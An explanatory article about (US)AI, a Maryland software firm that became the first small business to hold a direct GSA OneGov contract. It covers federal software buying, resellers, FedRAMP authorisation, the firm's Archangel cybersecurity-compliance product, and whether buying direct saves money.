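# (US)AI and the first direct OneGov contract between GSA and a small business

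## The October 2026 agreement and the OneGov programme

(US)AI is a Maryland software company that sells artificial intelligence tools to government agencies. In October 2026 it became the first small business to hold a direct contract under OneGov, the programme in which the US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates technology prices for the whole federal government. A direct contract is one between GSA and the company that makes the software, without a reseller. Most OneGov vendors are far larger companies, such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

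### What GSA and the firm agreed

Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on US government technology, reported the deal on October 23, 2026. According to Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, the firm will give government customers "significant discounts" through September 30, 2028 on software licences and on pilots, which are short, limited trials that agencies run before deciding on a full purchase. The federal fiscal year ends on September 30, so agencies can use the offer in fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028.

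The firm is known for what it calls its Intelligent Computing Platform. Carahsoft, which resells technology to governments, describes the firm's flagship product, Archangel, as a tool for managing cybersecurity compliance. No readily available announcement from GSA or the firm includes the discount rates, the terms of a pilot, the contract number or the list of eligible buyers.

In July 2026 GSA announced a OneGov offering with CORAS, another seller of AI software to agencies, and its terms give an idea of what those missing terms usually look like. The CORAS entry in *OneGov IT*, GSA's public listing of current offers, includes discounts of 80% on one product and 40% on another, an end date of September 30, 2027, and optional 90-day pilots. Only federal agencies are eligible to buy. These numbers can't be applied to (US)AI, because CORAS is only one vendor among many and discounts on the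 same listing range from about 20% to nearly the whole price.

The phrase "government customers" in Konkel's summary also leaves unclear who may buy. Most OneGov offers are open only to federal agencies, but a few extend further. Everfox, a cybersecurity company, also offers its discount to state, local and tribal governments.

The lack of a press release is probably not a reason to doubt the deal. Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for government contractors, noted that Everfox and the identity-checking company ID.me both appeared in GSA's listing without a formal announcement. (US)AI is also missing from the table of AI products on GSA's web page *Buy SI*, which GSA last updated on November 25, 2026, but this does not mean much either. The table lists only a handful of companies, omits CORAS too, and directs buyers to the separate OneGov portal for the rest.

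### (US)AI, USAi and "super intelligence"

The company (US)AI is easily confused with USAi, an unrelated platform that GSA runs. The two names are identical in a web address, which omits brackets and ignores capitals. Trade publications add to the confusion by writing the company's name as "US AI".

USAi is a shared service for federal agencies that want to try AI models before they commit to one. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), GSA's account of its own use of AI, describes the main parts as a chatbot for employees, a way for programmers to connect an agency's own software to the models behind the chatbot, and a console for running the same tests on several commercial models and comparing the answers. GSA's own staff use the chatbot for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising meeting notes. By November 2026, GSA was offering the platform to all federal agencies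 for a fee plus the cost of using the models.

USAi is a government service that GSA operates, and it includes models from various companies. (US)AI is a private firm, and agencies that buy from it license its product under a contract GSA negotiated.

The "SI" in "Buy SI" stands for "super intelligence", the heading under which GSA now files its AI pages. As late as July 2026, that part of the site was headed "Artificial intelligence" and had a link marked "Buy AI". According to headlines that ran beside Konkel's report, the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" in late September, and the State Department required the term in all its official communications in October. GSA presumably changed its wording in response, but the product table on the renamed page is still titled "Available AI Solutions and Pricing".

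GSA uses "superintelligence" (SI) for chatbot subscriptions and call-centre tools, whereas researchers normally use the word for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. On a GSA page, "SI" is best read as the agency's current term for any AI product, regardless of how capable it is.

### How federal agencies buy software

GSA manages federal office buildings and sets up contracts through which other agencies can buy goods and services. These contracts are meant to avoid repeated negotiations. If a hundred agencies need the same word processor, GSA can negotiate once for all of them.

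The Multiple Award Schedule, usually called "the Schedule", is GSA's long-running set of such contracts. A vendor first negotiates prices and terms with GSA, which then awards a contract listing what the vendor may sell to the government. Agencies place orders against that contract, sometimes through GSA Advantage, GSA's online shopping site. "Multiple award" means that GSA gives contracts to many vendors of similar goods, so agencies can choose among them.

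The vendor on a Schedule contract is often not the company that wrote the software. Procurement documents call the company that makes a product the "original equipment manufacturer", or OEM, a hardware term that federal buyers now also use for software. A reseller holds the government contract and sells the maker's product through it. For example, Everfox makes its security software, but the OneGov entry lists Govplace as the company authorised to offer the discount.

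Resellers fit new software into an agency's existing systems, handle delivery and payment terms, complete compliance paperwork and supply staff with security clearances. They also take a margin, which is one reason GSA would like to buy directly from software makers. On the *Buy SI* page in November 2026, GSA still directed buyers of Anthropic's, Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's products to a reseller. The exception was Perplexity, an AI search company, which had a link for ordering on GSA Advantage. GSA (2025) had announced a direct contract with Perplexity in November 2025, calling it the first of its kind, so (US)AI's contract was new because of the firm's size.

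Software that runs in the cloud, on a provider's computers instead of the agency's own, also needs authorisation through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. FedRAMP authorises services at three levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm would follow if someone stole or altered the data, or if the service went down. A service for public web pages might need only Low, while one that supports emergency response could need High. FedRAMP is also meant to avoid repetition, since a second agency can rely on much of the security review that the first one used.

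Even after a system receives FedRAMP authorisation, each agency must grant its own "authority to operate" before using it. GSA tells buyers that AI cloud providers must have a FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting one, so a company can appear among the available products before its review is complete. GSA has also been trying to speed up reviews through a track called FedRAMP 20x, which Whitman presented as a way to get generative AI tools to agencies sooner. ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, describes (US)AI's platform as authorised at the High level.

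FedRAMP reviewers assess the security of the service. The agency has to find out for itself whether an AI product gives accurate answers and is useful for the intended work, and pilots exist largely for that purpose.

### Why GSA created OneGov

A pre-negotiated Schedule contract does not guarantee that every agency pays the same price. Several resellers may offer the same software at different prices, and agencies negotiate their own deals when they order. GSA's *OneGov IT* states that different agencies "often pay different rates for identical products" and attributes this to fragmented buying and repeated negotiations. Each office negotiates separately, usually without knowing everything other offices pay, while the vendor knows what it charged each of them.

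GSA bases this diagnosis on government-wide spending data, reviews of prices on individual orders and comparisons between agencies that bought the same products. It describes the variation as wide but gives no figure in its public explanation. Differences in order size and contract length may justify some of the variation. An agency that buys fifty thousand licences for three years would expect a better price than one that buys two hundred for a single year. It is hard to tell from GSA's account how much variation remains after accounting for such differences.

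Under OneGov, GSA negotiates with a product's maker as if the federal government, which by GSA's count spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, were a single customer. Every agency then starts from the same baseline price and terms, whichever office places the order and whichever reseller handles it. Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing arm, described the idea to Fox Business as using "the federal wallet as one negotiating leverage point" (*Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*).

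The programme has no procurement law of its own. GSA relies on powers it already had under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchasing, including its authority to run the Schedule. The programme gained political backing from a 2025 executive order on consolidating procurement. GSA names the order as the foundation of OneGov and says it directs agencies to use centralised contracts for designated common IT needs. These are products and services that many agencies buy in much the same form, such as office software, cloud services and laptops.

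Under the Brooks Act of 1965, GSA controlled computer purchases across the government, and agencies needed its permission to buy their own until Congress repealed the law in 1996. GSA addresses the comparison in its OneGov guidance, saying that it does not intend "rigid, top-down controls". It expects agencies to follow the government-wide baseline, and it plans to encourage them through reporting requirements, purchasing metrics and regular contact with their technology and procurement chiefs. This is softer than requiring permission, but an agency that has to report why it bought elsewhere may not feel entirely free to do so.

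GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 and began with software. Many of the first deals were limited-time discounts. By January 2026 more than a dozen companies had signed up, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies' AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, told Nextgov/FCW that the programme had given agencies with little previous exposure to AI tools a way to buy them. Small makers were mostly still waiting, because GSA ranked makers by how much the government spent on their products and, as of its *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025), had not yet set a timeline for companies below the lowest rank.

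The public listing showed 22 current discounts on August 17, 2026 and 23 by August 29, after Everfox was added. These totals count offers rather than companies. Google had three of the 22, so there were 20 vendors. The totals also hide some turnover, because they count the offers on the page rather than those in force. An offer from Box, a file-storage company, had an expiry date of August 13 but was still listed as "currently available" more than two weeks later. It may have been extended without an update to the page, or it may have expired without being taken down. GSA's introduction to the listing also mentions Salesforce as a vendor, but the listing has no Salesforce offer.

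The early OneGov AI offers had short-term introductory prices that were close to zero. OpenAI charged a dollar per agency for ChatGPT, and Google charged 47 cents for Gemini. In September 2026 GSA announced a 27-month agreement that takes 50% off OpenAI's usage-based prices from October 1, which it called the first agreement in the next phase of its AI strategy. Anthropic's offer also changed, from a dollar per user to a 40% discount until January 2029. The vendors now charge by the token, a small unit of text, so an agency's bill grows with how much it uses the models.

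(US)AI's contract came a few weeks into this second phase. It runs until September 2028, so its length is closer to that of the newer, longer deals than to the one-year introductory ones. It may be similar to the newer deals only in length, since (US)AI sells licences and pilots, and nothing public indicates that it charges by use.

Washington Technology's *GSA strikes new OneGov deal with CORAS* (2026) reported that GSA wants the vendors it has already signed to extend their temporary discounts while they discuss becoming direct contractors on the Schedule. The agency also wants discounts on products other than software.

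### An agreement is not an order

News reports tend to describe a OneGov deal as though the government had bought something. It has not, or not yet. An agreement sets a price at which agencies may buy. The purchase comes later, if it comes, and it takes several steps:

1. GSA and a vendor settle on the products, the discount and an end date, and the offer becomes available through a government contract. For all 22 discounts on the August 17 listing that contract was on the Schedule, which makes it likely, though not certain, that (US)AI's is as well.
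2. An agency works out that it needs software of this kind and compares the products on offer.
3. The agency's contracting office follows the normal ordering procedure for the Schedule, which is in Subpart 8.4 of the FAR. It asks for quotes, keeps a record of how it made the choice, and gets whatever internal approvals the agency requires for a purchase of that size.
4. The agency places an order. Only now does it commit money, and only now does the vendor have a sale.

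GSA states explicitly that the current OneGov agreements are not exempt from the third step, so an agency must still compare competing products even when the listed price is low. Agencies may also negotiate a lower price than the OneGov price when they order.

An agency can give one of its contractors written authorisation to buy at OneGov prices if the purchase supports work on a government contract. For certain categories of product, GSA's Office of Centralized Acquisition Services may handle more of the purchase on an agency's behalf. In either case, agencies remain responsible for deciding what they need.

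A private company that negotiates a bulk discount can usually promise to buy in bulk. GSA presents the government as one buyer and can point to $100 billion of annual spending, but under these agreements it does not promise a vendor any particular share of it. A vendor that cuts its price is betting that orders will follow, because the listing makes its product easier to find and cheaper to try. A company the size of Microsoft, whose software most agencies already use, can be fairly confident of those orders. A small firm that few agencies have heard of has much less reason to expect them, although it may also gain more from the visibility.

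The largest number on the listing is Amazon Web Services' offer of "up to $1 billion" in credits across civilian agencies, to help them move to its cloud, modernise their systems and train their staff. How much agencies receive depends on how many of them take up the offer and how much work they move. Robles (2026), in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI*, reported a large total for the programme's savings, but discounts save money only when agencies use them.

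The contract allows (US)AI to sell its software to agencies on agreed terms until September 30, 2028. Agencies can start from a price that GSA has already negotiated, and can run a discounted pilot first. They have no obligation to buy, and the firm earns nothing from the contract until an agency places an order.

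## What (US)AI is and what its software does

(US)AI is the trade name of United Solutions, LLC, a company in North Bethesda, Maryland. David Nguyen founded it and is still its chief executive. According to HigherGov's *United Solutions*, a commercial compilation of federal registration records, the company dates from June 2003, registered as a federal contractor in 2005 and now does business as "US AI".

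Other records also link (US)AI to United Solutions. United Solutions owns the "US AI" trademark, which it first used in December 2023, according to TrademarkDir's *US AI*. GSA's vendor page, *United Solutions, LLC*, classes the firm as a maker of products and lists Macey Smith as the contact. Smith is also the contact in the press release in which Carahsoft (2026) announced that it would distribute (US)AI's software. The office address in NITAAC's *UNITED SOLUTIONS, LLC*, a page on a National Institutes of Health (NIH) contracting site, matches the one in Maryland Tech Council's *US AI*, the trade association's entry for the firm.

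The firm changed what it sells when it changed its name. Its federal registration still describes it as a "digital transformation company", meaning a consultancy that modernises an organisation's software and working methods, and lists blockchain, health IT, mobile apps and data dashboards among its fields. Its Maryland Tech Council entry promotes bubblee, a website where local entrepreneurs could present their work. The firm now offers security and compliance software, which Carahsoft's *Leading America's Intelligent Computing Revolution* presents as a replacement for consultants.

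### Federal customers and earlier projects

Agencies have committed about $60 million to the firm over 22 awards, according to Sweetspot's *UNITED SOLUTIONS, LLC*, another commercial compilation. The State Department accounts for $39.6 million of that, or about two thirds, NIH for $7.8 million, and an administrative office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for $6.2 million. G2Xchange puts the State Department's share at 55%, probably because it counts a different set of awards. G2Xchange also lists GSA's own purchasing arm, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as customers. These totals combine consulting and software, so they don't show how much agencies have spent on the firm's current products.

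The firm's best-known government work involved blockchain, a way of keeping a shared record in which nobody can quietly alter earlier entries. In 2017 GSA wanted to speed up FASt Lane, its quick route for awarding IT contracts on the Schedule. The process was meant to take 34 days, and Route Fifty (2017) reported that United Solutions and Sapient Consulting were developing a trial system to cut this to fewer than 10. GSA's *Recent Successes Inspire Our Way Forward* (2017) reported that the trial was complete and that the technology would automate financial reviews and the memos GSA staff prepare before negotiating. By November 2018 GSA planned to extend the work to the whole Schedule, according to Route Fifty's *GSA expands blockchain procurement pilot* (2018). It is unclear whether reviews ever became as fast as GSA had hoped.

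The second project, HHS Accelerate, addressed price differences within one department much like those OneGov is meant to remove across the government. Route Fifty's *HHS expects to roll out blockchain acquisition solution* (2018) explained that Accelerate combined blockchain with machine learning to give the department's buyers detailed pricing information in real time. In December 2018, it became the first blockchain system to receive an authority to operate from a federal agency. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal 100* (2019), an annual set of government technology awards, credited Nguyen with guiding the HHS team from an early trial to that authorization.

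According to MeriTalk's *Blockchain saving HHS 30M on first Accelerate contract*, a neural network built on Accelerate grouped ten years of HHS contracts and revealed price differences. HHS used the results to negotiate a discount of about 52% from one supplier. Jose Arrieta, then the department's chief information officer, expected the discount to save $30 million over five years. In January 2020 he also gave a range of $33 million to $40 million, according to FORUM's contracting news digest *MeriTalk*.

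These are forecasts from Arrieta, who oversaw the FASt Lane trial at GSA before moving to HHS and helping to start Accelerate. The negotiated discount is real, but how much it saved depends on how much HHS went on to buy.

It is also hard to tell how much credit United Solutions deserves. IACCM, an association for contract managers, says Smith led the team that worked with HHS on the platform. But FORUM's *NIH awards contract for Transition to HHS Accelerate* names another small company, Excelous, as the prime contractor leading the department-wide project. Accounts of the GSA trial have a similar gap. The author's note to Nayak and Nguyen's (2018) opinion article, *Blockchain AI and robotics how future tech will simplify federal procurement*, credits United Solutions with building the trial system and leaves out Sapient.

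The evidence is weakest for the CDC work. The firm claims in UMD Computer Science's *United Solutions*, a profile for a University of Maryland event, that it built the CDC's first emergency-response blockchain, and that the blockchain sped up deployments in disasters and saved lives. Nextgov/FCW reported that the CDC launched a blockchain project after seeing Accelerate, but the claims about the blockchain's effects come only from the firm.

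### How Archangel works

Archangel helps agencies check and document their cybersecurity. Federal agencies have to show that each computer system has suitable security controls, which are safeguards such as encrypting stored data or closing the accounts of people who have left. The main federal catalogue of controls, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has more than a thousand entries. Frameworks set out which controls a particular kind of system needs, and one of them, FedRAMP High, requires about 400.

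Governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software helps an agency manage this work. "Governance" covers who is responsible for which rules, "risk" covers what could go wrong and how badly, and "compliance" covers the evidence that the agency meets each requirement. In older GRC products, staff enter much of the evidence by hand, so the record can go out of date soon after they finish.

Continuous diagnostics and mitigation (CDM) means constantly scanning a network for risky devices, accounts and settings so that staff can fix the worst problems first. CISA also runs a federal programme of that name, which supplies such tools to civilian agencies. Archangel combines GRC with CDM, which should mean that new scan results update the compliance record without anyone retyping them.

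The software takes in text, such as security policies, supporting evidence and the frameworks themselves. It also takes in telemetry, the stream of logs and readings that computers produce about logins, network traffic and changes to settings.

Carahsoft's *US AI Solutions for the Public Sector* divides the work that follows among four modules:

1. **Exposure AI** labels the material with the controls it relates to. It uses machine learning to match text to controls, so it should be able to link a paragraph about password resets to the right control even if the paragraph never cites it. Frameworks overlap heavily, so an agency could then use one piece of evidence for several of them.
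2. **Guardian AI** scores how well the controls are working, identifies gaps and suggests improvements.
3. **Creator AI** drafts implementation statements, the written explanations of how a system meets each control. It takes account of inherited controls, which a system gets from its surroundings, such as the locked doors of a cloud provider's data centre.
4. **Threat AI** searches through logs and picks out the ones that most need a person's attention.

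Carahsoft also claims that Archangel validates an agency's defences "against real-world threats", but does not explain how. The software might compare the agency's settings with a list of known attack methods, which would show a buyer that a defence is switched on, or it might run simulated attacks, which would give some idea of whether the defence works.

It is also unclear exactly what the product's AI agents do. These are programs that can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Carahsoft describes them as recommending actions and "dynamically optimizing" an agency's defences, which implies that they change some settings themselves. It does not say which settings, or whether a person must approve a change first. Federal rules on AI agents may limit what an agency can allow. Carahsoft's *Archangel* also lists "self-healing infrastructure" as a feature, without giving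 details. Elsewhere Carahsoft calls the version with agents a "sentient cybersecurity system", but nothing in its product description suggests that the software can feel.

All of these product descriptions, including the claims that Archangel replaces manual audits and anticipates threats, come from the firm or from Carahsoft, which has a commercial interest in the product. ExecutiveBiz's *US AI Taps Carahsoft to Distribute Intelligent Computing Platform to Government* summarises the companies' press release and adds no testing. No accuracy figures, error rates or customer results are readily available for any of the four modules.

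### An example: checking multi-factor login

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a smart card or a one-time code. Suppose an assessor manually audits an agency system with 2,000 accounts every March. The assessor reads the implementation statement, interviews an administrator and checks a random sample of 40 accounts. All 40 pass, so the assessor records that the system meets the control.

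In April an administrator turns off the second factor for a contractor who is having trouble logging in, and forgets to turn it back on. Nobody checks again until the following March, when a new sample of 40 accounts has only a 2% chance of including that one.

Software of the kind Carahsoft describes would receive a record of the contractor's next login soon after it happened. It would link the password-only login to the multi-factor control, lower the control's score and flag the account. An agent would then recommend turning the second factor back on, or do so itself. The gap might last hours instead of a year or more.

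This example somewhat understates what a manual audit can catch. A careful assessor would also ask for a report on the login settings of every account, and a simple script can find a password-only login without AI. Archangel's AI is likely to be more useful for the parts of the job that involve a lot of reading and writing, but mistakes there are also harder to notice. For example, Creator AI might give the agency a well-written statement that every account uses multi-factor login when one does not.

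Automatic repairs can cause new problems. The flagged account might belong to a program that runs overnight and can't enter a code, so turning on the second factor would stop it from working. The software also can't check a system that sends it no data, so an agency would still need to identify any systems it hadn't connected.

### The Intelligent Computing Platform

"Intelligent Computing Platform" is the firm's name for a bundle of products and the cloud environment they run in. Carahsoft's *Intelligent Computing Platform* lists Archangel, Atom, Foresight, Foundation and Genesis as components. It describes the bundle as covering cloud infrastructure, cyber defence and "business orchestration", and mentions real-time financial information, but does not explain which component does what.

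The firm's trademark filing covers hosting and securing other organisations' applications, automatically building and deploying software, and monitoring logs for signs of a breach. It also covers chatbots that the firm trains for a particular organisation, and software for handling customer-service requests. If the platform does all of this, an agency could run its own applications on it as well as use Archangel. But a trademark filing only records what a firm sells under a name, and examiners do not test whether the software works.

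It is unclear whether the discounts that Konkel reported cover the whole bundle or only some of its components.

### What the FedRAMP authorisation covers

The platform's FedRAMP record is the strongest independent evidence about it. The FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public list of cloud services, shows five authorisations for a United Solutions product called "US AI". Each authorisation is a letter from an agency permitting use, and four of the five are reuses, which built on the existing security review. On the same list, Amazon's government cloud has 83 authorisations and CORAS has three. The count suggests that (US)AI's platform has passed agencies' security checks several times, but it doesn't show how much they use it.

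The entry on that list does not give a security level, so the claim that the authorisation is at the High level comes only from the firm and Carahsoft. A buyer can check the level on a product's full Marketplace page, where FedRAMP gives a class from A to D and labels Class D as High. The firm is also the source of the older claim that it built the first FedRAMP High infrastructure of its kind for AI.

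If the level is High, the platform has passed FedRAMP's most demanding security review, which covers areas including encryption, access to data and recovery after a failure. The provider also has to keep showing that its controls work. *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, a guide from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists continuous monitoring as one of the programme's main parts. The review and monitoring don't measure whether Exposure AI attaches the right labels or whether Creator AI's statements are true. In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritising conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely, but this only means an earlier review (FedRAMP, 2025).

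Carahsoft says the firm built Archangel "in" its authorised platform. An authorisation covers a defined set of components, called its boundary, and a product on an authorised platform can fall partly outside it. This could happen if Archangel sent an agency's security records to an AI model on another company's servers. Carahsoft does not name the models Archangel uses. Before a pilot, an agency would need to read the authorisation documents and confirm that both Archangel and its models are inside the boundary, especially as the records would describe the agency's own security weaknesses.

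## What makes a OneGov contract direct

From June 2026, agencies could buy Archangel through Carahsoft and its reseller partners. The October contract let them also buy it directly from (US)AI. The software should be the same either way, but a different company signs the contract, sends the bill and is responsible if something goes wrong.

### One order, two routes

Suppose an agency wants a year of Archangel licences. On the reseller route, it places the order with a company that holds a government contract. That company invoices the agency, keeps its margin and passes the rest to the maker, sometimes through a distributor that takes a margin of its own. On the direct route, the maker holds the government contract, and the agency orders from the maker and pays it. If the contract is on the Schedule, the routes compare like this:

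| | Reseller route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the contract with GSA | Reseller | Maker |
| Takes the agency's order and invoices it | Reseller | Maker |
| Answers to the government for the price | Reseller | Maker |
| Answers to the government for support and security | Reseller, which needs the maker to fix the product | Maker, which may hire others to help |
| Takes a margin on the resale | Reseller and any distributor | Nobody, though the maker may pay subcontractors |
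| Reports the sale and pays GSA's fee | Reseller | Maker |

The fee in the last row is the Industrial Funding Fee, a charge on Schedule sales that is currently 0.75%, according to GSA's *MAS and VA FSS Industrial Funding Fee (IFF) Rates*. Under GSA's *552.238-80 Industrial Funding Fee and Sales Reporting* (2020), a standard contract clause, the contract holder must report its sales every quarter. Buying direct therefore changes who pays the fee but doesn't remove it. The consultancy Coley GSA explains in *Who Pays IFF when Sourcing from another Contractor's GSA Schedule?* (2026) that GSA wants the fee only once if one Schedule contractor buys from another to fill an order.

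The legal relationship between the parties to a contract is called "privity", and it largely determines who can demand what from whom. Lawrence Hale, who runs GSA's IT purchasing category, said in FedScoop's *GSA plans to 'flip' the role of tech resellers with OneGov strategy* that when a reseller holds the contract and the software has a security problem, "we can't go directly to the publisher". GSA has to press the reseller, which then has to press the publisher.

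Makers that sell through resellers, in turn, may be unable to enforce their licence terms against the government. Avue Technologies sold software to the government through Carahsoft's Schedule contract, which included Avue's licence terms, and later accused the Food and Drug Administration and GSA of breaking them. In March 2024 a federal appeals court vacated a ruling against Avue, which gave software companies in this position some hope of suing the government, according to National Law Review's *Federal Circuit Opens the Door for Software Companies Selling Through Resellers* (2024). But the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears contractors' disputes with civilian agencies, dismissed Avue's claims for lack of privity, according to Whitcomb Law's *Avue v. HHS*.

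A OneGov contract is direct if the product's maker signed it. Resellers and other contractors can still do much of the work. FedScoop's *GSA leaders on OneGov* gives the example of a contract between Amazon Web Services and CMS, the Medicare agency. Amazon was responsible for the platform and its price, and GDIT, a federal IT contractor, worked as its subcontractor to fit the platform into the agency's systems.

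Negotiating with the maker is also not enough to make a contract direct, because GSA can agree on a discount with a software company and then send agencies to a reseller to order the software. In its public list of OneGov's benefits, GSA promises "Direct OEM Relationships" and, in the next item, access to the agreements "through value added resellers".

### Perplexity, ID.me and (US)AI

The Perplexity agreement of November 2025 clearly meets this definition. GSA announced that agencies could buy the company's research and drafting tool "through a direct contract" on the Schedule, at 25 cents per agency for 18 months. GSA called it the "First Direct to Government Deal" in the headline, but in the text claimed only a first "for frontier AI platforms" (the most advanced AI products). GSA said a FedRAMP 20x trial had made the deal easier. Perplexity's was then one of two AI services that had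 qualified for priority in FedRAMP's queue.

The price is too low for the deal to show whether direct buying saves money. If all 24 major federal agencies signed up, Perplexity would collect $6 in total, and a 6% reseller mark-up on that would be 36 cents.

ID.me is harder to classify. GSA describes its identity-checking service as a "direct OEM partnership", but a partnership is not necessarily a contract, and the entry does not name the contract holder. However, Kyra Stewart, who directs GSA's IT Vendor Management Office, said at an Alliance for Digital Innovation event that the Treasury Department had awarded ID.me a $1 billion deal in under 45 days. FedScoop, which reported the remarks, described the deal as similar to the Amazon contract. ID.me therefore probably holds the contract itself.

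The evidence that (US)AI's October agreement is direct is that Konkel calls it a direct contract. The firm's earlier arrangement was plainly with a reseller. In June, Carahsoft became its public-sector distributor and named the contracts that buyers could use. Federal agencies could order through SEWP V, a set of technology contracts that NASA runs for the whole government, or ITES-SW2, an Army software contract. The others, NASPO ValuePoint, TIPS and OMNIA Partners, mainly serve state and local buyers. Carahsoft did not name the Schedule, though it has sold other makers' software there, so the June agreement alone gave agencies no obvious way to order (US)AI's platform from the Schedule.

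Nothing public suggests that the October contract ended the arrangement with Carahsoft. An agency can probably still buy through SEWP V, but it is unclear whether the OneGov discount would apply there. GSA wants the same starting price in every channel, but (US)AI's terms could limit the offer to direct orders. Carahsoft might also work on direct orders as a subcontractor, so an agency that buys directly could still deal with some of the same people as before.

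### GSA's slow move away from resellers

Most OneGov vendors have not moved to direct contracts. GSA acknowledges that many early limited-time offers ran through resellers and calls this "an intentional transition period" that gives agencies and companies time to adapt before the move. GSA probably had not worked all of this out at the start. Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025) reported shortly after the launch that GSA was still writing the strategy it had announced.

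GSA's goal has been fairly consistent since then. Hale told a conference in September 2025 that the focus was "securing direct contracts with cloud and software OEMs", according to Washington Technology's *GSA's OneGov strategy won't be a one-hit wonder, officials say* (2025). In December GSA told vendors that it would always welcome discounts but was looking for direct relationships "as opposed to any reseller arrangement".

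Direct contracts have taken longer. In May 2026 GSA was "still in talks" with makers about direct contracts on the Schedule, according to Warren Blankenship, another of its purchasing officials. GovCIO Media & Research's *GSA to Extend OneGov Software Deals in Next Phases* (2026) reported his remarks. Blankenship said OneGov was in its second phase, in which temporary deals serve as a path to direct contracts. The third phase is meant to strengthen the direct relationships.

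Makers may hesitate to sell directly because they find federal requirements too burdensome, can't afford the staff and systems needed to sell to agencies (a problem for smaller makers), or are happy to leave the risk with a reseller, according to Federal News Network. GSA has also become more careful about how it describes the goal. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said in August 2026 that GSA would always want resellers involved, according to Washington Technology's *GSA's agenda for resellers focuses on service pricing transparency* (2026).

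### Does buying direct save money?

GSA argues that resellers add a margin, a direct contract removes it, the maker passes the saving on, and the agency takes on no new cost. If any of these claims is wrong, the agency may save less than GSA expects, or nothing.

Resellers add a margin, but its size and what it pays for are disputed. Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, said that mark-ups often come to 5% to 7%, and called them a tax on Americans that brought "very little benefit". MeriTalk's *GSA Asks 10 VARs for Contract Details, Taxpayer Friendly Pricing* reported the remark and his letter asking ten large resellers, including Carahsoft, to break down their costs and mark-ups. In an initial analysis, GSA later found "significant variance" in both the mark-ups and the services that came with them, according to MeriTalk, so an average may be a poor guide to a particular order.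 ExecutiveGov reports that GSA planned to cap mark-ups at 5%, with exceptions, and that the Pentagon drafted a rule requiring resellers to justify anything higher.

Resellers reply that the margin pays for real work. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a trade association for government contractors, argues that resellers with close ties to a maker can offer more competitive prices than ones that only pass products along. That may be true, but it compares two kinds of reseller and doesn't show that either charges less than the maker.

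The industry has a better point about services. In January 2026 GSA asked companies to explain what resellers add and how they set their prices. According to the Coalition for Government Procurement's *What's Next for Value-Added Resellers?* (2026), GSA concluded in its summary of the 136 responses that the value lies in the service and not in the mark-up on the product. The coalition adds that resellers do work for makers too, so some of the margin is the maker's cost of selling. This evidence is mostly about hardware, and much of it comes from companies with a stake in the answer. Still, Washington Technology reported that Stanton said at a webinar that it was "very challenging" to tell products and services apart when a single price covers both. If GSA can't yet separate them, it can't be confident that agencies get "very little benefit" for the money.

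A direct contract takes the reseller out of the chain of payment, but GSA expects makers to keep hiring resellers for logistics, financing, supply-chain security and staff with security clearances. Makers could include the cost of that help in their prices. GSA claims that direct relationships "eliminate hidden margins", though making those margins visible may be a more realistic hope. Stanton wants sellers to price products and services separately, and some companies told GSA they would. The coalition objects that commercial customers don't buy that way and that itemised prices could complicate fixed-price orders.

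For agencies to pay less, the maker also has to pass the saving on. It could instead leave its price unchanged and keep the saving as profit, or spend it on contract staff and compliance work that the reseller used to handle. GSA counters this by negotiating on behalf of the whole government, which gives it bargaining power, and agencies must still compare competing products before they order. This probably works best for widely used software with close substitutes. Outsiders can't check whether (US)AI has passed the saving on, because neither its prices through Carahsoft nor its OneGov prices are readily available.

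Finally, the agency may have to do more itself. A reseller can supply products from several makers, so an agency that buys each one directly has more contracts and suppliers to manage. GSA replies that the maker is responsible for meeting all the order's requirements, using subcontractors if necessary. But it accepts that OneGov does not assume "services become less expensive by changing who holds the contract". GSA's promise of savings is therefore much firmer for the software licence than for the work of getting the software running.

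A reseller's help with logistics matters little for software that runs in the cloud. A reseller's cleared staff could matter more, because anyone who connects Archangel to an agency's systems may see records of the agency's security weaknesses. Financing could matter too, because a reseller may pay the software maker before the agency pays, while a small firm selling directly has to wait. But (US)AI registered as a federal contractor in 2005 and spent years as a consultancy, so it is probably better prepared to sell without a reseller than most small software companies.

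Another argument for direct contracts, apart from price, is that they let an agency make demands of the company that can fix the software. At a George Mason University webinar covered by FedScoop, Hale asked whether it was fair to hold a small reseller responsible for flaws in a major manufacturer's product. With (US)AI the sizes are reversed, because Carahsoft is among the largest federal resellers and the maker is the small business. The agency gets a more direct claim, but against a firm that probably has less money to meet it.

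### An illustrative order

The numbers below are invented, except for GSA's 0.75% fee. The list price is $100,000, all of which goes to the maker, and the reseller's mark-up is 6%, the middle of Gruenbaum's range. In the last column, the maker raises its price by $4,000 to cover work the reseller used to do, and the agency pays someone else $2,500 to help with installation.

| | Through a reseller | Direct, no new costs | Direct, with new costs |
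|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's price | $100,000 | $100,000 | $104,000 |
| Reseller's mark-up | $6,000 | $0 | $0 |
| GSA's fee | $801 | $756 | $786 |
| Agency's bill | $106,801 | $100,756 | $104,786 |
| Separate installation help | $0 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Total cost to the agency | $106,801 | $100,756 | $107,286 |

The fee is 0.75% of the agency's bill, so it falls slightly when the price does. If all four of GSA's claims hold, the agency saves $6,045, or about 5.7%. With the new costs, it pays $485 more than it would have paid the reseller.

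Even the largest saving from removing the reseller is small next to a typical OneGov discount. The lower discounts on GSA's listing are around 20%, which would take $20,000 off the same list price, more than three times as much. A maker can also offer a large discount without selling direct, since many of OneGov's early limited-time offers ran through resellers.

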